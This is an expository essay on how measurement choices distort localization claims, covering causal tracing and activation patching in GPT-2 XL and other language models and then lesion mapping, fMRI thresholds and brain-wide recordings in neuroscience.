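1. Clean run: the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers store its activations.
2. Noised run: they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of normal token vectors, so the model loses most of the information about the subject.
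3. Restored run: they repeat the noised run but put back one or more of the stored activations, and let the later layers continue from there.

Arora (2023), in *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, reproduced this example. The probability of "Seattle" was 97.6% in the clean run and 2.6% in the noised run. The effect of an activation is the amount of probability it brings back:

effect = P(right answer, restored run) − P(right answer, noised run)

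Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring only the residual stream at the last subject token after layer 15 raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points. Because the residual stream accumulates the outputs of successive layers, this shows that much of the needed information is at that token by layer 15, but not that layer 15 retrieves it.

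To find the layers that retrieve the fact, Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs. Restoring a single MLP had "generally negligible" effects, which they took as a sign that the information accumulates over many layers. They therefore restored ten neighbouring MLPs at once, plotting the result for layers l − 4 to l + 5 at layer l. The curve peaked at layer 17 with 6.6 points, while restoring ten attention outputs at the same token recovered only 1.6. The peak at layer 17 therefore measures the combined effect of the MLPs in layers 13 to 22.

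### What a moving window does to a flat network

Patching a window of layers spreads a single layer's effect across neighboring layers in the profile. If the MLP in layer 17 alone produced the effect, every window containing it would show the full effect, and the curve would be high from layer 12 to layer 21.

A window also runs out of layers at the ends of the network. The appendix by Meng and colleagues confirms that they clipped it there. With layers numbered from 0 to 47, the number of layers restored for the point at layer l is:

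n(l) = min(47, l + 5) − max(0, l − 4) + 1

Now suppose every MLP has the same effect, e, and the effects simply add up. The true profile is flat, but the curve has height n(l) · e:

| Plotted at layer | Layers restored | Number | Height of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–5 | 6 | 60% |
| 2 | 0–7 | 8 | 80% |
| 4 to 42 | l − 4 to l + 5 | 10 | 100% |
| 45 | 41–47 | 7 | 70% |
| 47 | 43–47 | 5 | 50% |

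The flat network appears to have a broad middle region that matters more than its ends. Arora's code clips the window in the same way, but its window runs from l − 5 to l + 4, so the first point covers five layers and the last covers six.

Clipping can't explain the peak that Meng and colleagues found, though. It lowers only nine of the 48 points and leaves the curve level from layer 4 to layer 42, while their curve rises around layer 17 by more than the 95% confidence intervals. The problem is much worse in a small model. In a 12-layer model, the same window is complete only when centered on layers 4, 5 and 6. From the first layer to the last, the windows restore 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 layers, which would look like a peak in the middle of the network. Researchers can avoid this false peak by plotting only the full windows.

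### One layer at a time

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the window contributes to the peak. They restored each MLP of GPT-2 XL separately, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sums with the effect of restoring the same number of layers together. With noise and probabilities, as in the original study, the peaks compared as follows:

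| Layers in the window | Peak when restored together, relative to the sum of single layers |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

The single-layer curve had only a weak peak, near layer 15. If the ratio of 1.59 also holds for the facts used by Meng and colleagues, restoring the ten MLPs at their peak one at a time would bring back about 4.2 points in total. Each MLP would bring back about 0.4 points, or about 2% of what the noise removed.

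Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why patching a window of layers together has a larger effect than the summed effects of patching each layer alone. First, if researchers restore only the MLP output at layer 15, the MLP at layer 16 still receives a mostly noised residual stream and adds a wrong output. Patching a window that includes layer 16 replaces that output too. Second, several layers may jointly carry out a step that none can do alone, such as greatly boosting the right answer.

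The probability scale probably adds to the difference. If ten equal increases in the log-odds of the right answer together raised its probability by 6.6 points from 8.5%, the gains measured one at a time would sum to only about 5.2 points, a ratio of 1.27. The scale can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% across different scores, including one that doesn't use probabilities.

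The middle MLPs may well matter in either case. But if the layers work jointly, the effect should be attributed to the group, and if patching the window blocks damage, part of the peak's height doesn't come from retrieval.

### Noise, or a different landmark

Zhang and Nanda also tried damaging the input with 145 matched pairs of prompts, like the earlier pair about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, instead of noise. With windows of five layers, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but matched prompts gave hardly any peak. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

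They suspect that noise puts the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training. Restoring an activation may then repair a general breakdown as well as supply the missing fact. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small, which had to finish sentences with the right one of two names. Certain attention heads copy the name they attend to. On normal sentences, these heads gave the right name an average attention of 0.58. With noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that guide them brought back the model's full preference for the right name with matched prompts, but only about half of it with noise.

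The peak may also be lower because, in a matched run, the unpatched layers still carry a coherent wrong answer, Rome, which the restored MLPs' contribution must outweigh. A noised run has no such competing answer. A weak effect with matched prompts is therefore compatible with the MLPs retrieving the fact.

Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the results with noise are "illusory or overly inflated", and they report a case with the opposite pattern. When they patched single MLP layers in the 28-layer GPT-J on addition and subtraction problems, matched prompts gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. On multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. So researchers can't correct for noise by shrinking every peak by a fixed amount.

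The other half of the original claim, that recall happens at the last token of the subject, also depends on the measurement. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided them by the total at the subject's middle tokens:

| Damage to the input | Scored by probability | Scored by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompt | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

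The logit difference is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. With noise corruption and this metric, the subject's middle tokens had a larger total effect than its last token. Meng and colleagues themselves show exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token for recalling the manufacturer is "Windows".

### Evidence that needs no window

Meng and colleagues had two further arguments, neither of which relies on restoring ten layers. In the first, they restored the residual stream at one layer but froze the MLP outputs at that token in their noised state. This removed the effect of restoring the lowest layers and hardly changed the effect of restoring higher ones. Freezing attention produced no such difference. The early residual stream therefore depends on later MLPs to turn the subject into a useful description, a process that is mostly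 complete by the higher layers.

This is good evidence that MLPs matter, but weaker evidence about which ones. Freezing everything after layer 5 disables 42 MLPs, while freezing everything after layer 40 disables seven. Even if all MLPs contributed equally, the early layers would lose the most.

The second argument came from changing the model. Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites one fact by slightly changing the weights of one MLP. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, for example, GPT-2 XL also described him as a physician in other contexts. They tried edits at different layers and tokens. The edits worked best at the last subject token, and carried over best to new wordings at around layer 18, close to the peak of the causal trace.

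### Does the trace show where to edit?

That match is between two averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether it holds for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one with windows of five MLP layers, and used ROME to replace the fact at each of nine layers. If a trace shows where a fact is stored, edits should succeed more often at layers with a strong tracing effect.

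Larger tracing effects did not predict greater edit success. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so the tracing effect added almost nothing once the layer was known.

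These particular numbers are less damaging than they look, because ROME hardly ever failed. Its average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. With so few failures, there was little variation for the trace to predict, and the 94.7% must come almost entirely from the difference between the last layer and the others.

But Hase and colleagues also ran many other versions, with different editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those versions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for the trace to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. This maximum came from a task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject.

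Traces also varied a lot between individual facts. Many peaked outside the layers that ROME and its successor edit (4 to 9), for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Some of this variation may be noise, since choosing one peak per fact is prone to the errors described in the previous section.

The study refutes the idea that a fact's trace shows which layer to edit. It also weakens Meng and colleagues' second argument. If an edit works at nearly any layer, including layers where the trace shows little effect, then a successful edit at layer 18 doesn't show that the fact was stored there beforehand. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

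The editing results do not refute the claim that middle MLPs supply facts when the unedited model runs. Hase and colleagues say this, and they regard causal tracing as a reasonable way to study where the information is. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well, not that each fact has its own layer. Their conjecture fits the editing results better than the common reading of their paper does.

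### Other models, and paths with gaps

More recent work supports a broad version of the account for some model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models, with 100 known facts for each. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP layers at the last subject token again had large effects. (They call these layers "early" where Meng and colleagues wrote "middle". Layer 17 of 48 is about a third of the way through, so either word will do, but readers who compare papers by these labels may see a disagreement that isn't there.)

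In Qwen models, by contrast, attention in the earliest layers had larger effects than the MLPs, and these effects were most concentrated in the fourth layer. A DeepSeek model showed the same pattern, but it is not an independent case because it is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further. Meng and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2022, when early attention mattered more in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2.

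The Qwen result is less secure than the GPT one because the tests conflicted. Returning the early attention outputs to their noised state should have removed the effect but barely reduced it. Choe and colleagues concluded that this test was too weak and used a harsher one, setting the outputs of attention or MLPs to zero over five consecutive layers. That test supported the role of early attention.

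The harsher test also has an edge effect. Its window starts at the plotted layer and cannot extend past the end of the network, so in the 16-layer Llama model the last four points remove only four, three, two and one layers. Late layers would seem less important even if all layers mattered equally. This doesn't affect the comparison between attention and MLPs, because both have the same windows, but it means the decline towards the output is not evidence of early recall.

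*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) is the newest challenge to the idea of a continuous range of layers. For each fact, it uses repeated activation patching to search for the smallest set of layers that the subject's representation must pass through for the model to answer correctly. These sets are often small, with gaps between the needed layers, and the same fact can have more than one sufficient path. The paper concludes that no single layer or range of layers is responsible for a given fact.

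A window of ten adjacent layers could not have revealed such gaps, because it restores the needed layers and the skippable ones together. Averaging over 1,000 facts then smooths out any remaining differences. Both findings can be true. If each fact depends on a few scattered layers, and those layers are more often in the first half of the network, the average will show a hump there even though no single fact depends on all the layers in it. However, a layer that the model can skip may still contribute when it isn't skipped, so a smallest sufficient set may leave out layers that normally take part.

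The evidence now suggests that, on average, MLPs in roughly the first half of GPT and Llama models contribute a lot to recalling facts. It doesn't support the claim that facts are stored in a narrow band of layers, and in Qwen models it is uncertain whether MLPs even play the leading role.

Some researchers have changed how they use windows as well. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, studied how a 12-layer GPT-2 model does multi-step arithmetic. They first patched single layers, as Zhang and Nanda recommend, and found only marginal effects. They then settled on windows of two neighbouring layers and two neighbouring tokens, because larger windows might inflate the result. They also published plots for several window sizes side by side, which showed broadly the same flow of information.

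## Brain regions that were missed because nobody recorded there

Neuroscientists have been assigning functions to parts of the brain for more than 150 years, long enough to find and correct some false localization claims. In this comparison, brain regions correspond to layers, and full coverage is much harder to get. A researcher can store every activation of an open model, but an electrode records only nearby neurons, a scanner loses the signal from some tissue, and strokes damage some regions far more often than others.

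### Grid cells

In 1971, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported neurons in the rat hippocampus that fired when the animal was in a particular place. The evidence for these place cells was limited at first (8 of 76 recorded cells, as Moser, Moser and McNaughton (2017) note in *Spatial representation in the hippocampal formation*), but later work confirmed the finding. Researchers then asked where the hippocampus gets its information about location. Its main cortical input comes from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Cells in early recordings there had only a weak preference for particular places, which suggested that the hippocampus turned a vague signal into a precise one.

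Those recordings came from the intermediate part of the medial entorhinal cortex, as Jain, Jakhalekar and Deshmukh (2017) explain in *Navigational Strategies and Their Neural Correlates*. This part feeds the intermediate hippocampus, where place cells are also less precise. The most precise place cells had been found in the dorsal (upper) hippocampus, which gets its input from the dorsal entorhinal cortex. The early studies had not recorded from the dorsal entorhinal cortex, so they compared the most precise part of the hippocampus with a less precise part of the entorhinal cortex.

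With help from the neuroanatomist Menno Witter, May-Britt and Edvard Moser realized that earlier studies had recorded too far down in the medial entorhinal cortex, and they moved their electrodes. In 2004, their group reported that cells near the region's upper border predicted a rat's location as accurately as place cells do, while cells further down did not. Since one team found both results with one method, the weak spatial tuning in the earlier studies was probably real, but it didn't hold for the whole region.

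The new cells fired at several regularly spaced spots, but the group could see the full pattern only after moving the rats to a larger enclosure. *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex* (2005) reports that each of these grid cells fires whenever the rat stands at any corner of an imaginary grid of equilateral triangles covering the floor. The group therefore needed better coverage of the rat's surroundings as well as of its brain. A study of a language model can miss a pattern in the same way if it examines the right layer with too narrow a set of prompts.

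Researchers have reported grid-like cells in mice, bats, monkeys and humans (Moser, Roudi and colleagues, 2014, *Grid cells and cortical representation*). *Brain and Immune System Part II*, a 2025 review, describes grid cells as a key component of the medial entorhinal cortex. After discovering them there, researchers also recorded them in two nearby regions, the presubiculum and the parasubiculum.

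Grid cells' contribution to place cells is less settled. Jain and colleagues report that inactivating an area called the medial septum breaks down the grid pattern, but place cells keep firing at their preferred locations, though less strongly. Place cells therefore can't depend on grid cells alone.

James Ranck discovered head direction cells, which fire when an animal faces a particular direction, by accident. He was trying to record from the subiculum, but some of his electrodes ended up in the dorsal presubiculum, where he found the cells. Other researchers later found them in many cortical and subcortical regions.

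### Word meaning and the anterior temporal lobe

Most accounts of how the brain understands speech used to give the main role to the upper and rear parts of the temporal lobe, on the side of the brain. They left out the ventral anterior temporal lobe, which is the underside of the lobe's front end.

One reason researchers missed activity under the front of the temporal lobe is that functional MRI (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen, gives a weaker signal where tissue borders on air or fluid, as it does there. In *Dual-echo fMRI can detect activations in inferior temporal lobe during intelligible speech*, Halai, Parkes and Welbourne (2015) treat this as the crucial problem, and add that many scans may not have covered the whole brain. PET, an older method that uses a radioactive tracer, had already shown activity in the region when people understood speech.

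Halai and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that pooled 58 experiments on speech comprehension but did not identify the ventral anterior temporal lobe as a key area. Only three of the experiments used PET. If every PET experiment found a region and every fMRI experiment missed it, the region would appear in only about 5% of the experiments and look like a chance finding.

Halai and colleagues tested whether a better scan would find the missing activity. Their scanner took two images, one after 12 milliseconds and one after 35. The early image loses less signal near air, while the late one is more sensitive to blood oxygen elsewhere. Eighteen people listened to normal sentences and to sentences made unintelligible by inverting the sound frequencies. With the two images combined, normal speech produced more activity than inverted speech in the left ventral anterior temporal lobe, as well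 as in the familiar upper areas on both sides.

Their data also show how a whole-brain scan can leave out part of the brain. Analysis software divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and by default drops those with too weak a signal. In one area where PET had found activity, the software kept 20% of the voxels when it used the late image alone and 72% when it used the combined image. Switching off this filter restored all the voxels, but the late image still showed less activity there. The late image therefore had both low coverage and low sensitivity in this area, and a reader who saw only the final map could easily have mistaken the blank area for inactive tissue.

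The corrected scan is better evidence that the ventral region was active than of how its activity compares with that of other regions. Activity there was weaker than in the upper temporal lobe, but Halai and colleagues point out that this may be because only the early image contributes much in the ventral region.

Stroke studies had missed the anterior temporal lobe for a different reason. Traditional models of comprehension drew on Wernicke's aphasia, in which patients lose much of their ability to understand speech after a stroke. Robson, Zahn and colleagues (2014) list the damaged areas of 12 such patients in *The anterior temporal lobes support residual comprehension in Wernicke's aphasia*. All 12 had damage to the upper temporal lobe, and only three had damage listed in the anterior temporal lobe. Averaging their lesions would link comprehension to the rear of the lobe even if the front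 also supports it.

Even a stroke that hits the anterior temporal lobe usually damages only one side. Rice, Lambon Ralph and Hoffman (2015), in *The Roles of Left Versus Right Anterior Temporal Lobes in Conceptual Knowledge*, note that such damage has mild effects that only sensitive tests detect. In semantic dementia, both sides waste away and patients gradually lose their knowledge of what words and objects mean. Each side seems to compensate for damage to the other, much as a second copy of a fact in another activation can hide the effect of a patch.

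Robson and colleagues also scanned their patients, using a method that corrects for the distortion near air. Activity increased in the ventral and anterior temporal lobes on both sides while the patients judged whether pictures showed, or written words referred to, living things. This suggests that these areas support the patients' remaining comprehension.

Rice and colleagues pooled 97 imaging studies and found that anterior temporal activity was mostly on both sides of the brain. They included only studies that had reported activity in the region, so their results don't show how often an ordinary scan misses it. They also warn that some researchers draw the boundary of the "anterior temporal lobe" so far forward that they exclude much of the underside, where the evidence for a role in meaning is strongest. Several methods now support the region's involvement in word meaning, and much of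 the remaining debate is about what each side contributes.

### Strokes follow the blood vessels

To find out which regions a function depends on, researchers compare the brain damage of patients who have lost the function with that of patients who haven't. The usual method tests each voxel separately, which doesn't work well because damage to one voxel isn't independent of damage to others. A blocked artery damages everything it supplies, so some regions are nearly always damaged together.

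Suppose that damage to any part of area A causes a deficit, and that area B has nothing to do with it. One artery supplies B and the front half of A, and another supplies B and the back half. We compare 100 patients who have the deficit with 100 who don't:

| Damaged area | Patients with the deficit | Patients without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front half of A | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Back half of A | 50 | 0 | 50 |
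| B | 100 | 10 | 90 |

B has by far the strongest association, although damage to it does nothing. A control group did not prevent this error, and more patients would not prevent it either.

Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014) measured the size of this error in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*. They needed deficits with a known location, so they combined the scans of 581 real stroke patients with invented deficits:

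1. Choose one voxel and declare that damage to it causes a deficit.
2. Label every patient whose stroke included that voxel as affected.
3. Test all voxels for an association with the label, as an ordinary study would.
4. Measure the distance from the chosen voxel to the centre of the significant cluster.

They did this for each of the 90,469 voxels that at least four strokes had damaged. The average error was 15.7 mm, enough to put a function in the wrong lobe. The errors were also in consistent directions that followed the blood vessels. For example, many locations in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes shifted towards the middle cerebral artery. A second study of stroke patients would probably repeat the error, so agreement between studies is weak evidence that the location is right.

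The error was no smaller when Mah and colleagues simulated functions that depend on a whole area instead of a single voxel. It averaged 15.9 mm from the centre of the cluster and 15.2 mm from its most significant voxel. This comparison matters because the centre may seem a crude measure in the single-voxel simulations, where the cluster always contained the true voxel.

They also simulated a deficit that follows damage to either of two areas, one frontal and one parietal. Researchers had proposed both as the basis of visuospatial neglect, in which patients ignore one side of space. The standard analysis put the centre of the critical region in the superior temporal gyrus, which is outside both areas. An earlier study of real patients had placed neglect in that gyrus. The simulation shows that damage to two other areas could have produced that study's result, though it doesn't prove the study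 wrong.

Mah and colleagues propose analysing all voxels together with a classifier, which can learn that damage to B adds nothing once damage to A is taken into account. In the simulations, this method recovered both true areas. But it needs hundreds to thousands of patients, and Mah and colleagues caution that it may not work for functions that depend on more than two areas.

### The insula and speech

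The longest-running dispute of this kind is about speech apraxia, difficulty planning the movements of speech. In 1996, Dronkers placed its cause in part of the left insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the frontal and temporal lobes. *Speech apraxia and oral apraxia* (Conterno, Kümmerer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the debate that followed.

The main objection is that large strokes of the middle cerebral artery very often damage the insula, and speech apraxia usually follows a large stroke. In 2004, Hillis and colleagues argued that researchers should also ask how many people with insular damage have the disorder. For example, if 90 of 200 stroke patients have insular damage, and those 90 include 36 of the 40 patients with speech apraxia, then 90% of patients with the disorder have insular damage, but only 40% of patients with insular damage have the disorder. Dronkers had partly anticipated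 this objection by including patients without speech apraxia as a control.

Hillis and colleagues linked the disorder to the left inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area, the traditional speech area. Some later studies also linked it to that gyrus, while others linked it to the precentral gyrus behind it or, again, to the insula.

Conterno and colleagues studied 137 patients with recent strokes, using a method that considers all voxels together. Of these patients, 28 had both speech apraxia and oral apraxia, a similar difficulty with movements such as blowing or licking the lips. This combination was associated mainly with damage to the insula, even when the analysis included only patients with aphasia, a more general language impairment. But two patients had speech apraxia alone, and both had damage to the precentral gyrus and an intact insula. Two cases are enough to show that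 speech apraxia can occur without insular damage.

The association with the insula is harder to interpret. The analysis included only voxels that were damaged in at least ten patients, so a rarely damaged region could not have appeared in the results. The researchers also corrected for the size of each stroke, which Mah and colleagues say can add distortion because strokes that reach the cortex tend to be larger. The sample of 137 patients was also small, since the method may need thousands.

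Pracar, Biondo and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Dronkers, defend the insula's importance in *The neuroanatomy of Broca's aphasia*. This is a broader condition of halting, effortful speech that often includes speech apraxia. They compared 39 people with lasting Broca's aphasia with 41 who had recovered from aphasia after a stroke. For each voxel, they subtracted the share of recovered patients with damage there from the share of Broca's patients, and kept voxels with a difference of at least 55 percentage points. The resulting map covered 99.2% and 93.6% of two subregions of the insula, but at most 23.4% of any part of Broca's area. (The paper's abstract and its results section name different subregions for the first two figures. In either case they are shares of tissue, not of patients.)

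The subtraction can't rule out the blood vessels as an explanation, although that was its purpose. In the example with areas A and B, a cutoff of 55 points would keep B and drop both halves of A. The groups probably also differed in the size of their strokes, since Pracar and colleagues say that strokes causing Broca's aphasia are normally quite large. Their results are good evidence that insular damage accompanies lasting Broca's aphasia, but whether it causes the speech problems is still open.

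### Looking only where the theory points

Many imaging studies test only one region of interest. This makes an effect in that region easier to detect, because testing every voxel requires a much stricter cutoff to avoid false alarms, but it distorts the literature as a whole.

Suppose ten brain regions, including the amygdala, respond equally to frightening pictures. A whole-brain study has a 0.2 probability of detecting the response in each region, while a study that tests only the amygdala has a 0.6 probability of detecting the response there. Twenty studies of each kind would produce, on average, 16 reports of amygdala activity and four for each of the other nine regions. Someone who counted papers would think the amygdala was four times as important as any other region.

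Research on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) could easily miss brain regions because nobody recorded there. In the field's most cited model, PTSD involves an overactive amygdala, an underactive medial prefrontal cortex and an abnormal hippocampus, so these are the obvious regions to test. *A Review of fMRI Affective Processing Paradigms Used in the Neurobiological Study* (Negreira and Abdallah, 2019) finds only partial support for the model.

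A meta-analysis of 19 studies found that people with PTSD had more amygdala activity in response to reminders of their trauma than to neutral material. That difference might not be specific to PTSD, since reminders of a trauma might affect anyone who lived through it. When the same meta-analysis compared people with PTSD to others who had experienced trauma, the differences were not in the amygdala but in the retrosplenial cortex and the precuneus, two areas near the midline at the back of the brain that are not part of the model.

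Two smaller meta-analyses, of 12 and 8 studies, also found differences in the precuneus, but in opposite directions. Individual studies disagreed about the amygdala too, with some finding it more active in PTSD and others less, depending partly on the comparison group. The amygdala may still play a role, because a whole-brain comparison can easily miss a moderate effect in a small region. But these results mean that the number of papers reporting amygdala activity is a poor measure of how much the amygdala matters relative to other regions.

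Negreira and Abdallah's summary table avoids part of the problem. It marks whether a finding also appeared in a whole-brain analysis. A dash means that a study tested for an effect and did not find it, and an empty cell means that the study did not test for it. A table of results by layer could make the same distinctions.

### Recording almost everywhere

The best way to avoid these errors is to cover the brain evenly, which has recently become possible in mice. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), working as the International Brain Laboratory, point out that earlier researchers usually chose regions based on previous recordings and known connections, which tends to lead researchers back to the same regions.

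Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on one task. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre, earning water if correct and hearing a burst of noise if wrong. The researchers inserted probes 699 times, following a grid that covered one side of the brain, and reached 279 areas. The main analysis used 62,857 clearly separable neurons from the 201 areas that had enough of them.

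| Signal | Period analysed | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the pattern | first 100 ms after it appeared | 0.5% of neurons, most often in visual areas |
| The mouse's choice | last 100 ms before the wheel moved | 4% of neurons, across many regions |
| Reward or noise | first 200 ms afterwards | nearly all regions |
| Speed of the wheel | from 200 ms before to 1,000 ms after movement began | 163 of 201 regions |

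The results for choice, reward and movement are strong evidence against the idea that a few specialized regions handle a task like this, but they don't show that every region with a signal uses it. Most of these results come from decoding, the same kind of evidence as a probe on a language model. The reward signal may also largely reflect licking, as Meshulam and colleagues acknowledge.

The visual signal was more restricted, but the table exaggerates the contrast because the periods differ in length. The fairest comparison is between the pattern and the choice, since the researchers analysed 100 ms for each with the same tests. Eight times as many neurons responded to the choice as to the pattern. Even this comparison is imperfect because visual information takes time to spread. In several midbrain and hindbrain areas, it appeared only after about 100 to 120 ms, when the analysed period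 was ending or already over. Another analysis, which pooled the neurons of each region, found a significant visual signal in 104 regions. The visual signal seems more concentrated than the others, but it reaches well beyond the classical visual areas.

Coverage was uneven even in this study. Larger regions got more recordings, and some tissue yielded fewer usable neurons, perhaps because densely packed cells are harder to tell apart. Meshulam and colleagues therefore warn that failing to find a signal in a region does not prove it is absent there. Their maps show regions without a significant result in grey and regions they did not analyse in white.

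Some regional differences remain even with broad coverage. In *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 50,000 neurons in mice that licked left or right depending on a tone. They filmed the mice and measured how much of each neuron's activity they could predict from the video. Movement signals were widespread again, but the video explained 17.6% of the variation in neural activity in the medulla, at the base of the brain, and 10.4% in the midbrain.

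A difference like this could come from the tool. Wang and colleagues tried three: one tracked only the nose, tongue and jaw, another compressed each video frame into 16 numbers, and the third trained a neural network on the video directly. The neural network explained more than four times as much variation as the tracked points, yet the order of the brain areas stayed the same. The relative differences also held across stages of the task. Some parts of the thalamus had stronger movement signals than others, and differences in how often the neurons fired did not explain this pattern.

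Activity in the medulla also tended to predict movements that came slightly later, as we would expect from an area that controls the face and tongue. The video showed only the face and paws, so the ranking might change for other movements. But Meshulam and colleagues, whose mice turned a wheel with their paws, also found that neurons in one part of the medulla followed the movement especially strongly.

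## Brain maps in which thresholds hid widespread activity

Functional MRI covers far more of the brain than electrodes do, but most of what it measures is left out of the published figure. To make an fMRI map, researchers test each voxel separately for a difference between two conditions, such as watching a flashing pattern and resting. They then color only the voxels that pass a cutoff and leave the rest blank.

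The cutoff has to be strict because a typical whole-brain scan involves roughly 50,000 tests, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* (Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues, 2014). If the two conditions didn't differ at all, a cutoff of p < 0.05 would still colour in about 2,500 voxels, and p < 0.001 about 50. But a stricter cutoff also lowers statistical power (called sensitivity in the earlier examples), the probability that a study detects a real effect. When power is low, the map shows a few bright spots on an empty background, even if most of the brain responded.

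### Two simulated brains

Cremers, Wager and Yarkoni (2017), in *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI*, tested how well studies of ordinary size can tell local effects from widespread ones. They simulated a slice of brain with 4,713 voxels in 10,000 people, each of whom also had a score on some behavioural measure, such as a personality trait. They did this twice, with different truths:

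- Diffuse: activity in about 72% of the voxels correlated weakly with the trait, at 0.05 to 0.14 in either direction.
- Localized: activity in 3.8% of the voxels correlated strongly with it, at 0.61 to 0.8 in either direction.

They then drew 2,000 random samples of 10 to 150 people and kept the voxels that passed p < 0.01. In the localized brain, average power reached 85% with 20 people. In the diffuse brain, it was still below 9% with 150. Yet every sample of any size from either brain had at least one true effect detected.

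That is possible because there were so many effects to find. With 30 people, a voxel whose true correlation is 0.1 has about a 2% chance of passing the significance threshold, but 2% of the roughly 3,400 voxels with an effect is still about 70. A researcher who needs one significant finding to publish will get it, and won't notice that the analysis missed 98% of the voxels with an effect.

The cutoff also makes the surviving effects look stronger than they are, which is selection inflation again. In a sample of 30, a correlation must reach about 0.46 to pass p < 0.01. The strongest true correlation in the diffuse brain was 0.14, so any correlation on the map is at least three times too large. Samples of 30 from the diffuse brain showed a few spots with high correlations, as the localized brain would. In a second sample, the spots were usually somewhere else. Cremers and colleagues call the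 tendency of small studies to make diffuse effects look localized a "localizationist bias".

The two simulated brains differ in both the strength and the extent of their effects, so the simulation can't separate the influence of strength from that of extent. A brain with weak effects in a few places would also be hard to recognize from 30 people. Cremers and colleagues consider that case less likely, but their simulation doesn't rule it out. It shows that a sparse map from a small sample is almost no evidence of localization, but it doesn't show that effects in the brain are widespread.

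### Which one real data resembled

For real data, Cremers and colleagues used scans of 485 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. The participants watched short films of shapes that either seemed to interact or moved at random. Brain activity differed enough between the two kinds of film that many of the main regions could be reliably detected with samples of 15 people.

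The results were different when the researchers correlated each person's response to the films with agreeableness, a personality trait. In the full sample, the strongest correlation at any voxel was 0.25. Samples of 30 almost never showed correlations in the same places, and because this analysis used a threshold of p < 0.001, a correlation in a sample that size had to reach about 0.57 to appear on the map. These results looked much more like the diffuse simulation. Low power is therefore a much bigger problem for studies that compare people than for studies that compare two conditions in the same people, at least when the conditions differ as clearly as these did.

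Analyzing larger units can make effects easier to detect. In *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference*, Noble, Mejia and colleagues (2022) examined connections between brain regions in 1,000 people doing seven tasks. In samples of 40, methods that look for single connections or small clusters had 80% power for at most a quarter of the connections, while methods that test whole networks had 80% power for more than half of the networks. But the network methods were less precise, since only about 70% of the connections in a detected network showed the effect. Researchers face the same tradeoff between power and precision when they choose whether to make a claim about one layer or a band of layers.

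Noble and colleagues also report that fewer than 1% of detected effects were false. But they counted an effect as false only if it went in the wrong direction, which assumes that every connection has some effect.

### A hundred runs per person

In 2012, Gonzalez-Castillo, Saad and colleagues scanned three people during a simple visual task. They collected 100 runs from each person, far more than usual, and averaged them. Averaging n runs divides the noise by √n, so 100 runs reduce it tenfold.

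The effect on a map can be dramatic. Take a brain in which a tenth of the voxels respond strongly and the rest respond one-tenth as much. Suppose that the strong response is four standard errors above zero in a single run, and that the cutoff is 3.1:

| Runs averaged | Strong voxels detected | Weak voxels detected | Share of the brain shown as active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 0.3% | 8% |
| 25 | 100% | 14% | 22% |
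| 100 | 100% | 82% | 83% |

The brain is identical in all three rows. After one run, a reader would see a small active area and little else.

In the real experiment, the share of the brain that appeared active also grew as the researchers averaged more runs. With all 100 runs and a more flexible analysis, over 95% of the brain showed signal changes timed to the task.

The flexible analysis mattered because the standard one tests for a signal that rises when the task starts, stays up and falls when it ends. A region that responds only at the start and the end, or whose signal drops during the task, fits this shape badly and may not reach the cutoff even if its response is clear. The standard analysis is therefore less sensitive in some regions than in others. Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues let the shape vary and found that it differed substantially across the brain.

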